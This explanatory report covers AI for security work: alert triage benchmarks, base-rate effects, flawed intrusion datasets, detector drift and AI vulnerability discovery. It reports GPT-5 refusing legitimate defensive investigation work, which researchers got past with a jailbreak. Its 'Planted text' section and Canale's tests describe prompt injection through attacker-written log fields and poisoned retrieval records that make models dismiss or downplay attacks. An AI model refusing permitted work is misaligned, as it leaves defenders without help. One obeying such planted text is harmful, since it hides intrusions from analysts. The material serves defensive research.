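Attacks made up 18% of the main ALERT-BENCH sample, a much larger share than an operations centre is likely to see. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, a false alarm rate of about 1.2%. Suppose a centre receives 100,000 alerts and 1 in 1,000 comes from an attack. If AIDA performed as it did in the test, it would escalate 97 of the 100 attack alerts and about 1,200 benign ones. Only about 7.5% of the escalated alerts would come from attacks, compared with 94.8% in the test. If 1 alert in 10,000 came from an attack, the rate Yang and colleagues measured, that share would fall to about 0.8%.

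Even so, this tool could be very useful. Analysts would review about 1,300 alerts instead of 100,000 and would miss only three of the 100 real ones. This would cost about $11,000. But more than nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be false, so analysts might not take them seriously, which is the problem Axelsson raised in 1999.

People are not especially good at this work either. *SIR-Bench* (2026) gives figures for tier-2 analysts, the more experienced staff who receive escalated cases. They catch about 85–90% of true attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms. AIDA's figures are much better on both counts, but the alerts were different, so this doesn't show that AIDA is better than an analyst.

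Analysts can also use an agent without trusting it with the most serious alerts. Canale first let language models judge every alert in the simulation. Google's Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but it also removed 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. A smaller Gemini model removed 17. An attacker could make the models miss more attacks by planting a plausible excuse in the logs, such as a note that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool. These excuses worked better than direct instructions to classify the activity as benign.

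Canale then added a fixed policy. Any alert with a high enough risk score went straight to an analyst, and the model could close the others only if its stated confidence was high. The complete system, which also used better detectors, found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the other 25 attacks. In three further simulations it dismissed four, so the policy reduced the danger but did not remove it. Such a policy also depends on the risk scores, because the model can still close the alert for a real attack that scores low.

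### Does a newer model solve the problem?

GPT-4.1 was already an old model when Tsegai and colleagues tested it, and newer models have done better on some triage tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 135 alerts, 55 of them real. The last column of the table applies its results to a centre where 1 alert in 1,000 is real.

| Model | Real attacks recognised | Benign alerts wrongly flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
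|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 0 of 80 | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 7 of 80 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 12 of 80 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 34 of 80 | 0.2% |

GPT-5's result is impressive, but 80 benign alerts are too few to show that its false alarm rate is low enough. A model that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign alerts would still have about a 5% chance of classifying all 80 correctly. If 1 in 1,000 alerts were real, that model's precision would be about 2.5%. Measuring a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of benign alerts.

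The task was also easier than ALERT-BENCH because Jajodia and colleagues gave the agent a recording of the network traffic around each alert, so it did not have to work out where to look. That may explain as much of the difference as the newer models do.

When language models are given the evidence, they can also raise false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on system logs from 51 attack and benign scenarios. Several did well at recognising stolen data, but on the other tasks the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual names and large volumes of activity seemed to trigger these errors, much as they would in an anomaly detector.

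Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on 25 full investigations, with 229 questions about what the attacker had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation correctly, but got everything right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got everything right in five. One wrong answer often led to another, because an agent that fails to extract a malicious file can't determine what it does. GPT-5 treated some of this defensive work as a violation of its usage policy, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to get it to finish.

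### Following a trail and hunting without one

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could trace a whole intrusion from a brief alert, using 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies. Agents using GPT-5.5 found 82–88% of the indicators of the attack, such as the addresses and websites the intruder used, but only 61–72% of the indicators they reported were genuine. A company that blocked everything on such a list would cut off quite a few innocent addresses. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 did not solve the problem either.

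The agents did worst when there was no sharp anomaly to follow. When an employee downloaded large numbers of files before resigning, the agents found only 50–66% of the relevant events. The employee had permission for each download, and only the overall pattern was suspicious.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring agents to support every claim with specific records. For example, a file's creation might appear in one record and the program responsible in another, so the agent would need both. The agents began with three leads, two of which came from harmless background activity. Across eleven models, they retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could establish, but their final reports left out much of that evidence and cited enough for only 25.0%.

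Judging an attack remains difficult even with the right evidence. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models short collections of relevant records and asked how far the attack had progressed. The four possible answers were equally common, so guessing would have scored 25%, while the best model scored 44.44%.

The hardest version of the job is threat hunting, in which an analyst searches for intruders without an alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on this task, using 26 simulated attack campaigns. The agents searched databases of 75,000–135,000 Windows log records and had to report the exact times of the malicious events. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

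The models also failed a test that allowed for many misses. To pass, an agent had to find at least half of the malicious events for each of 13 attacker tactics, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this for five tactics and the other models for none.

Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells security agents, so it has an interest in showing that a model needs more than a basic set of tools. SecurityBrief quotes its claim that a model with a sophisticated harness has reached 95% accuracy in customers' systems. A good harness may well help, as AIDA's did, but accuracy is the wrong measure, because a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.9% accurate in a centre where 1 alert in 1,000 is real.

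## Why do detectors that do well in tests fail in use?

A detector's test score measures its performance on one collection of data. In use, it must handle other networks, newer software and attackers who are trying to evade it. Even the score on the original data can mislead, because the detector may have learned a quirk of how researchers assembled the data.

### The closed world

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) is the classic account of this problem. By then, researchers had been publishing machine-learning detectors for years, but few organisations used them. Machine learning works best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while anomaly detectors are appealing because they might find attacks that don't. That works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity, so that anything unfamiliar is probably an attack. This is called the closed-world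 assumption. It fails on real networks because people install new programs and use old ones in odd ways every day, and most unfamiliar activity is harmless.

Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning in defence, but they advised designers to give a detector a narrow job. A designer who knows exactly which attack to look for can choose features connected to that attack and explain to an analyst what an alarm means.

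*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviewed 89 public datasets and found that most of these difficulties remain. Real network traffic contains private information, so companies rarely share it. Labelling it is expensive because even experts may disagree about whether a connection was malicious. Most public datasets therefore come from laboratories, where researchers build a small network, imitate its users with software and then attack it.

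### Learning the wrong thing

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent what the detector would meet in use. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, or training on information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. Three other mistakes each appeared in more than half of the papers: relying on laboratory tests alone, using unsuitable performance measures, and paying too little attention to attacks on the detector itself.

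Mistakes in method don't always change results much, so Arp and colleagues measured their effect in a few cases. In one, they trained Drebin, a well-known Android malware classifier, on benign apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The first version had partly learned which store an app came from, as Google Play's web address was one of its five strongest signs that an app was benign.

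They also re-examined Kitsune, the group of small autoencoders that learns a network's normal traffic. One of Kitsune's tests used a recording of Mirai, a malicious program that takes over cameras and other connected devices. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Kitsune flagged 88.2% of the malicious packets, while a simple rule that only counted the packets in each ten-second window flagged 99.6%. The attack sent so many packets that almost any detector would have found it, and the benign traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. Kitsune may still be good at finding attacks that send less traffic, but this test did not measure that.

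Some of the worst problems are in the datasets. CICIDS2017, which contains traffic from a simulated office network under attack, is one of the most widely cited. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined its raw traffic and found that 25.9% of the flow records were meaningless. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a closing message, but the program that made the records ended each flow at the first one. It then put the few remaining packets into a new flow with the same label as the original. In several attack categories, these leftover flows made up half of the records.

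The labels had problems too. The dataset's makers labelled traffic between an attacking machine and its victim as an attack if it fell within a certain period, even when the attacker sent no data. One tool was supposed to overwhelm a server by holding connections open, but it sent the server requests to close them.

After Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records, classifiers scored higher on this data than anyone had previously reported. Flawed data can therefore make a detector look either better or worse than it is, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

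Datasets that are too easy are hard to spot, because a high score gives nobody a reason to investigate. Flood, Engelen and colleagues audited seven popular datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found doubtful design choices in all of them. In UNSW-NB15, they could separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy using little more than the protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, neither of which had any apparent connection to how the attacks worked. In CICIDS2017, the attacks meant to overwhelm a server all requested the same web page. In 97% of these flows, the server sent back nearly the same number of bytes, a total that never occurred in the benign traffic.

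Researchers can quickly compare a complicated model with a simple rule, or find out which features matter most to the model's decisions. Either check would have revealed several of these problems. Inspecting the raw traffic takes much longer, and Flood and colleagues found signs of it in very few of the 38 papers they reviewed.

### From one network to another

One way to test what a detector has learned is to try it on a dataset from another source. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three standard models on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, a dataset from a network of connected devices. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had 95.08% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 38.07% on TON_IoT.

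Logistic regression, the method in the earlier example of a small classifier, failed after the move despite scoring 77.79%. The published figures imply that about 77.9% of the TON_IoT records were attacks, so a program that labelled everything an attack would have scored slightly higher. The last column and last row of this table follow from the same figures.

| Model | Accuracy on UNSW-NB15 | Accuracy on TON_IoT | TON_IoT attacks flagged | TON_IoT benign records flagged |
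|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 38.1% | 38% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 89.5% | 77.8% | 99.8% | Practically 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.5% | 25.9% | 5% | 2% |
| Label everything an attack | About 64% | 77.9% | 100% | 100% |

The random forest did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of the benign records than of the attacks. Some pattern that indicated an attack in the first dataset must have been more common in harmless traffic in the second. When the datasets were swapped, with training on TON_IoT and testing on UNSW-NB15, all three models scored below 40%, while labelling every record an attack would have scored about 64%.

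This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of changing networks. The two datasets record different things, so the models could use only the seven features the datasets share, while the tests within one dataset used all its features. Some of the fall may come from losing the other features. Both datasets were also among the seven that Flood and colleagues criticised, and a model that learns the quirks of one laboratory's data will do badly on another's. Even so, there seems to be little reason to trust the 95% as a forecast for a third network.

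The usual remedy is to train the detector on the network it will protect. This removes the biggest mismatch, but most organisations have few recorded attacks of their own, and the detector learns to treat the activity of any intruder already inside as normal. A cheaper compromise is to buy a detector trained elsewhere and run it on local traffic for a few weeks before relying on it. Analysts can then check a sample of its alarms to estimate the local false alarm rate. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows about the attacks the detector missed. The organisation would have to pay experts to stage attacks, and they can stage only the kinds they think of.

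### Detectors go out of date

Concept drift is a change over time in benign or malicious behaviour that makes a trained detector outdated. Phone makers change their operating systems, developers adopt new tools, and criminals write new malware. The rule a detector learned from last year's examples may no longer be right.

Researchers often test a classifier by shuffling all their examples and setting some aside, which hides how poorly it may detect new malware families. If a family has 100 variants spread over three years, 10 random variants might go into the test and the other 90 into training. The classifier then trains on close relatives of every test file, including some that criminals wrote later. In real use, the defender has no examples of a new family when its first variant arrives.

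Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. On shuffled data, the Android malware classifiers Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the classifiers scored 0.58 and 0.32. The proportion of malware also affected the results. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on shuffled data in which 90% of the apps were malware, a proportion similar to one in its original evaluation but far higher than phone users encounter.

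In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held out the last month of each year to measure starting performance. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees one after another.

| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged |
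|---|---|---|---|
| Months kept back from 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The last column shows why drift is easy to overlook. The share of benign apps that the detector flagged went down, so a company watching only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving, even as the detector missed more than half of the malware.

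The scores behind these averages varied widely from year to year. They dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024, so a detector's age alone is a poor guide to how well it works. No security company would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, and the decline can be small over shorter periods, as the 12-week test by Joyce and colleagues showed.

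Retraining is the standard remedy, and most of the effort goes into getting new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilise. A company that retrains every month has to use labels that may still change, and these are least certain for the newest malware, which is the main reason for retraining. It can reduce the work with active learning, in which people label only the examples the model classifies with the least confidence. A model trained on new examples can also stop recognising old malware, so the company has to keep some old examples in the training data. A later version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

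Testing in time order takes less work than retraining, but it leaves less data for training, produces lower scores and needs more care than it seems to. Some detectors read flows in windows of, for example, 20 at a time. If each window starts one flow after the last, neighbouring windows share 19 flows, and some flows can end up in both the training and the test data. *ST-GAT* (Parkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the errors that still inflate published results. Another is scaling or selecting features using the whole dataset before splitting it, which gives the model information about the test data.

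Parkar and colleagues avoided both errors with their own detector, whose F1 score averaged 0.967 across traffic types. However, they used a successor to CICIDS2017 in which Engelen and colleagues had found the same leftover-flow problem, and the two rarest attack types had only three and nine test windows.

Software meant to detect drift can have the same weaknesses. Flood and colleagues re-examined CADE, which looks for samples unlike those in its training data. In its test on network traffic, each attack took place within a short period, and CADE had access to the time of every flow. When Flood and colleagues removed the times and used corrected data, CADE's F1 score stayed above 0.99 for two of the three attack types but fell from 0.87 to zero for the third, repeated password guessing.

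### Opponents who adapt

Drift would happen even without attackers trying to cause it, but they also change their methods to avoid detection. This can work because a classifier measures things that tend to accompany malice. The thief in the earlier flow example could therefore get a lower score by sending the data in small portions. The author of a malicious file has even more freedom, because a small part of the file does the harm and the rest can resemble almost anything.

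In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found a flaw in Cylance's antivirus product, which relied heavily on machine learning. Its model was much more likely to rate files as safe if they resembled a particular video game. Malicious programs often passed as benign when harmless material from the game was added to them, although they worked exactly as before. Cylance disputed how general the bypass was and issued a fix. Such a fix removes one misleading association, but the model may have others that nobody has found.

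Much academic research on evasion assumes an attacker who knows the model's internal workings and calculates which small changes to an attack will most lower the score the model gives it. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) argues that real attackers usually use simpler methods. Among fraudulent web pages that had given a commercial detector trouble, it found tricks such as altering a company's logo. An attacker with a stolen password, like the Equifax intruders, may not need to fool the model at all.

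Arp and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing detectors against attackers who know how the detectors work. The two positions are compatible if these tests are used to find out how badly a detector could fail, and records of real evasions are used to decide what to fix first. The tests may matter more now than when Apruzzese and colleagues wrote, because AI agents can cheaply write and try out many versions of a program, which may make methods practical that were too much trouble for criminals in 2022.

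### Planted text

A language model that reads logs has a weakness that older classifiers lack. Attackers write part of a log themselves, such as the address they request from a web server or the username they try. They can use those fields for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions or false statements in material that a model will read. They need no access to the defender's systems, because the server records the text automatically.

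*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, using artificial logs and four kinds of planted text. The model had to classify each event, summarise it or recommend a response. Text disguised as computer code and plain orders to ignore earlier instructions almost never worked. False claims of authority made the model label 68% of the malicious events benign when it had no defences. Text that imitated the log's layout worked best against summaries, with a success rate of 96%. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling the event benign outright, so a safety check that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

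They then compared three defences. The first told the model that the log fields were untrusted data. The second added a filter for suspicious phrases, and the third replaced that filter with a limit on the answers the model could give. The middle column of the table gives each defence's average over all four kinds of text. The right-hand column averages only false authority and imitated layout, because an attacker is unlikely to choose a kind that fails.

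| Defence | Success, all four kinds | Success, the two effective kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 33.2% |
| Marked fields and a phrase filter | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Marked fields and limited answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

The defences cut the success rate by more than half, but either effective kind of attack would still have succeeded almost a quarter of the time. Newer models may resist better, because GPT-4o-mini is small and old and was the weakest of the four models in the triage comparison by Jajodia and colleagues. But Canale's planted excuses showed that newer models are not immune.

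Pandey and Bhujang had also built a simulated analyst from earlier research results. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but the real success rate was zero. Model makers have evidently trained against that trick, so a defender who tested only for it would conclude that the system was safe.

An attacker can also tamper with the reference material that a model uses. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that retrieves similar past flows from 2,000 labelled records and passes them to a language model, which then classifies the new flow. When the model received a single past record containing planted text, 35–55% of the attempts changed the label. Adding four clean records reduced this to 0.6–2.4%. Retrieving more records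 was a simple and effective defence, but it depends on most of them being clean.

The other attack was to add records of real attacks labelled "benign". One or two of these made no difference. At a rate of 30%, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.270 to 0.167. Apurba and colleagues designed a defence that moved suspicious records down the list. They describe it as recovering 57% of the clean score, but the detector kept about 62% without it. From a rate of 10% upwards, the detector did slightly worse with the defence than without it, apparently because the reordering also pushed out useful records.

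This detector was not good enough to deploy in any case. On the same 499 flows, a conventional classifier scored 0.678 before any attack. The language model also took about 1.9 seconds per flow, so processing a million flows one at a time would take about 22 days.

### Using several layers

Since any one detector can be fooled, defenders usually run several. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and have a false alarm rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. If an alarm from either one counts, the pair misses an attack only when both miss it:

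recall = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

false alarm rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second detector catches four-fifths of the attacks the first one misses, but it nearly doubles the false alarms, which is a serious problem when most alarms are already false. If the defender requires both detectors to agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, but recall also falls, to 64%.

Real detectors are seldom independent. Two classifiers trained on the same dataset may have learned the same quirk of that dataset, in which case the second adds cost but very little protection. Combining methods that use different evidence works better, such as a file classifier, a record of what programs do when they run, and monitoring of account activity. An attacker who disguises a file still has to run it, and one who logs in with a stolen password still has to reach the data, so another method may detect the attack.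 However, each layer needs its own data, tests and retraining, so a small organisation may do better to maintain two layers than to run five without maintaining them.

A language model can be one of these layers if its authority is limited. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific log fields behind any judgement that an event is benign, and treating its output only as advice when an alert is serious. Canale's fixed policy for high-risk alerts limits the model in a similar way. These rules reduce the savings that made the model attractive, because people have to read alerts it could have closed.

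## How does AI find unknown software flaws?

Tools that look for vulnerabilities have a big advantage over attack detectors because people can often check their answers. If a tool predicts that an input will make a program write to memory it shouldn't touch, someone can run the program on that input. If the program crashes in the expected way, the flaw is real, and anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the test. An analyst investigating an intrusion alert can't rerun the event and has to rely on the logs alone.

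### Fuzzing and static analysis

A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs and checks for crashes or other errors. To test an image viewer, it might start with a few ordinary image files, known as seeds, and flip bits, delete sections or splice two files together. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further, so they gradually reach code deeper in the program.

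A fuzzer needs a test driver, a short program that passes each input to the code under test. A sanitiser also helps, by adding checks that stop the program as soon as it does something forbidden, such as writing outside the memory set aside for it. Without these checks, the program may carry on after such an error. Memory errors matter because an attacker who controls what the program writes can sometimes take it over. They are common in C and C++, which leave much of the memory management to the programmer.

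Fuzzing rarely meets strict conditions by chance. If a program rejects every file that doesn't begin with one four-byte code, random bytes will match it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. At 10,000 attempts a second, a match would take five days on average. Starting from valid files avoids this problem, but compression and encryption are harder, because a small change to the input scrambles everything that follows.

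None of this requires AI, and AI has not replaced it. The Chrome browser's security team reports in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code.

Static analysis works on source code as well as on suspicious files. A typical analyser traces data from where outsiders can enter it to operations they could abuse, such as a database command, and raises an alarm if it finds no check along the way. It can cover code that a fuzzer never reaches, but it often misses context. For example, it might flag a line that copies a user's name into a 256-byte space without checking the length, even though another part of the program has already rejected any name over 100 bytes. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that code scanners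 have long had a reputation for findings that look plausible but turn out to be wrong when someone checks them.

### Classifiers that label functions

Researchers borrowed the machine learning approach that had worked for malware. They collected functions with and without known vulnerabilities and trained a model to tell them apart. Published scores were good for several years, until *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined the data closely.

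Research teams had labelled the largest datasets automatically, marking every function changed in a vulnerability fix as vulnerable. But programmers often alter other code at the same time, so many labels were wrong. An earlier check of BigVul, a widely used dataset, had found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable actually were. In addition, 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared in its training data. The teams had also split their data at random instead of by date.

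Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, with better labels, no exact copies and a split by date. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 score of 0.683 on BigVul but only 0.031 on PrimeVul. Only about 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable. If the test portion had the same mix, a program that labelled every function vulnerable would have scored about 0.057, higher than StarCoder2. When the researchers gave GPT-4 vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions, it did no better than guessing.

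Those models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The pairs are still a demanding test, and *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses 5,480 of them to compare newer detectors. Even a better model would be limited by seeing only one function, because whether a function is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere, like the check on the user's name. The classifier also outputs only a score, which gives a programmer nothing to run.

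### How an agent found a flaw in SQLite

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, described a different approach, in which a language model would work like a human security researcher. They hoped to find "unfuzzable" flaws. Their framework, Naptime, grew into Big Sleep, an agent that can browse source code, run a program on its own inputs, and use a debugger to pause the program and examine its state.

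Big Sleep made its first real discovery in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and Google Project Zero (2024) published extracts from the agent's work. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the programmers might have missed. This is easier than searching a whole program with no starting point. Attackers also search this way, because similar flaws are often found near each other.

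One change affected how SQLite handled conditions in queries on virtual tables, whose contents the program computes on request. The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged that the conditions might get mixed up and named two functions to examine. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it, but the test failed because it needed an add-on that this copy of SQLite didn't have.

The agent read the error message, searched the code for available virtual tables, and chose one that generates a series of numbers. It then wrote a new query to reach the suspect code. SQLite crashed, but in a different function from the two the agent had named. That function used a column's number to calculate a position in a list. It didn't handle −1, the special column number SQLite uses for a row's identifier, so it calculated a position before the start of the list.

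Until the crash, the agent had been vague about what it was looking for. It then correctly identified the cause, wrote a test for exactly that case, and produced a summary that was nearly ready to send. A check that the developers had left in the test copy had stopped the program. Release versions omit such checks, so there the program would probably have corrupted its own memory in a way an attacker could exploit. Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release.

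Fuzzers had been testing SQLite for years. The main public set-ups missed this flaw because one left out the relevant extension and another contained an older version of the function. The Big Sleep team then ran a fuzzer with a suitable set-up for 150 hours of processor time without finding it. The comparison was a little unfair to fuzzing, because that fuzzer is poorly suited to text such as database queries. The team thought a fuzzer built for one specific target would probably find at least as many flaws as the agent.

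In July 2025, Google's Sandra Joyce (2025) reported in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google's threat analysts had found signs of the plan, which narrowed the agent's search. By mid-2026, Google was running Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, every 24 hours on all new changes to Chrome's code. In May 2026, the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Another Google agent found a flaw that had been in Chrome for over 13 years. It would have let an attacker who had taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

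### What a crash proves

Vulnerable lines of code, like attacks, are rare, so an agent that reads a large program will propose many flaws that don't exist. Suppose it proposes 1,000 and 20 are real. A developer who checked them all would waste 98% of the effort. Now suppose the agent must produce an input that triggers each flaw before reporting it, and it manages this for 15 of the real ones and none of the others. The developer gets 15 reports, all of them real, but misses the five real flaws that the agent couldn't trigger. The test has cut the false alarm rate almost to zero, which Axelsson's calculation showed to be the hard part of detecting anything rare.

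Some crashes are only a nuisance, and it takes further work to find out whether an attacker could do more than crash the program. The absence of a crash is even weaker evidence that an input triggers no flaw. One flaw in a 2025 competition crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away correct answers. The triage agents that took an empty search as a sign that nothing had happened made a similar mistake.

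### The AI Cyber Challenge

That competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. It is the largest public test of AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had taken part, analysed the competition in *SoK* using the finalists' code, the organisers' database and discussions with the teams.

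The final lasted about 143 hours. Each system received $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and nobody could intervene once it had started. The scored tasks used 24 real open-source projects written in C or Java, including the network analyser Wireshark and curl, a tool for transferring data. The organisers had planted flaws in these projects, writing most of them by hand so that models couldn't recall them from training. Each task covered either a whole project or only a recent change to one.

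A system could earn points in four ways:

- up to 2 for an input that triggered a flaw
- up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working
- up to 1 for judging whether an alert from a static analyser was correct
- up to 7 for linking the items that belonged to the same flaw, with a penalty for a wrong link

The first three lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers also multiplied each task's score by

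1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r was the share of submissions that were correct. At 90% correct, a team lost practically nothing. At 40%, it lost 13%.

Five of the seven teams combined fuzzing with agents that looked for flaws directly, and the other two relied on fuzzers with some help from language models. The simplest use of the models was to write seeds. A model read the test driver, worked out what sort of input it expected, and wrote a short program to generate such inputs. When a fuzzer could not get past a condition, several teams had a model read the code and write an input that satisfied it. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, built its Buttercup system around two standard fuzzers and used a language model to supply them with test cases.

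The agents that searched for flaws directly began with a list of suspicious places in the code, identified by static analysers, a model, or both. They then tried to write an input that would reach each place and trigger the flaw. Most teams passed failed attempts to the fuzzers, which could sometimes turn a near miss into a crash. In some systems the fuzzers also reported which code they had reached, which helped the model choose its next attempt.

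### The results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. On the day of the awards, DARPA's Andrew Carney gave the number of planted flaws as 70 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reported that the teams had found 77%. The organisers later reviewed their records and reduced the total to 63, which raised the share found to 86% and put the share patched at 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the corrected figure but still has its original date of 8 August, so 86% can look like the earlier number.

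At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only approximate. The 54 is also the teams' combined total. Trail of Bits found 28 flaws and patched 19, so even a very good single system could miss more than half.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at first. Zhang and colleagues count 25, and OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that the security company Ada Logics eventually reproduced and confirmed 27.

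DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, but Carney's slides count any of the four kinds of submission as a success, including a verdict on someone else's alert. Trail of Bits spent about $39,600 in the final, or roughly $2,100 for each flaw it patched. That is still cheap compared with expert labour, but it excludes the $2 million each finalist received to develop its system.

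| Team | Final score | Correct submissions | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $103,000 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $40,000 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $32,000 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | $75,000 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | $58,000 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | $40,000 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | $7,000 |

Team Atlanta won by such a margin largely because its system kept running. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working after the third and fourth phases respectively. Theori would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty for wrong submissions. Another team lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them.

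To find out how much the language models had contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run. It found 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs tended to need more structure. Its task was easier than the contestants' because the researchers gave it only the test drivers that could reach a flaw.

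The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Many of these could be reached only with input that random changes almost never produce, such as a PDF file with a compressed section. A model can read the code, see that the data has to be compressed, and compress it. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about a recent change, so the systems had a rough area to search. Some flaws that neither approach found required calculations with encrypted data, and the models kept making mistakes in those calculations.

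The systems also missed a few flaws that the fuzzer could find, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, some ran out of disk space or memory on Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 test drivers of 455 megabytes each. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Why patches are harder to check

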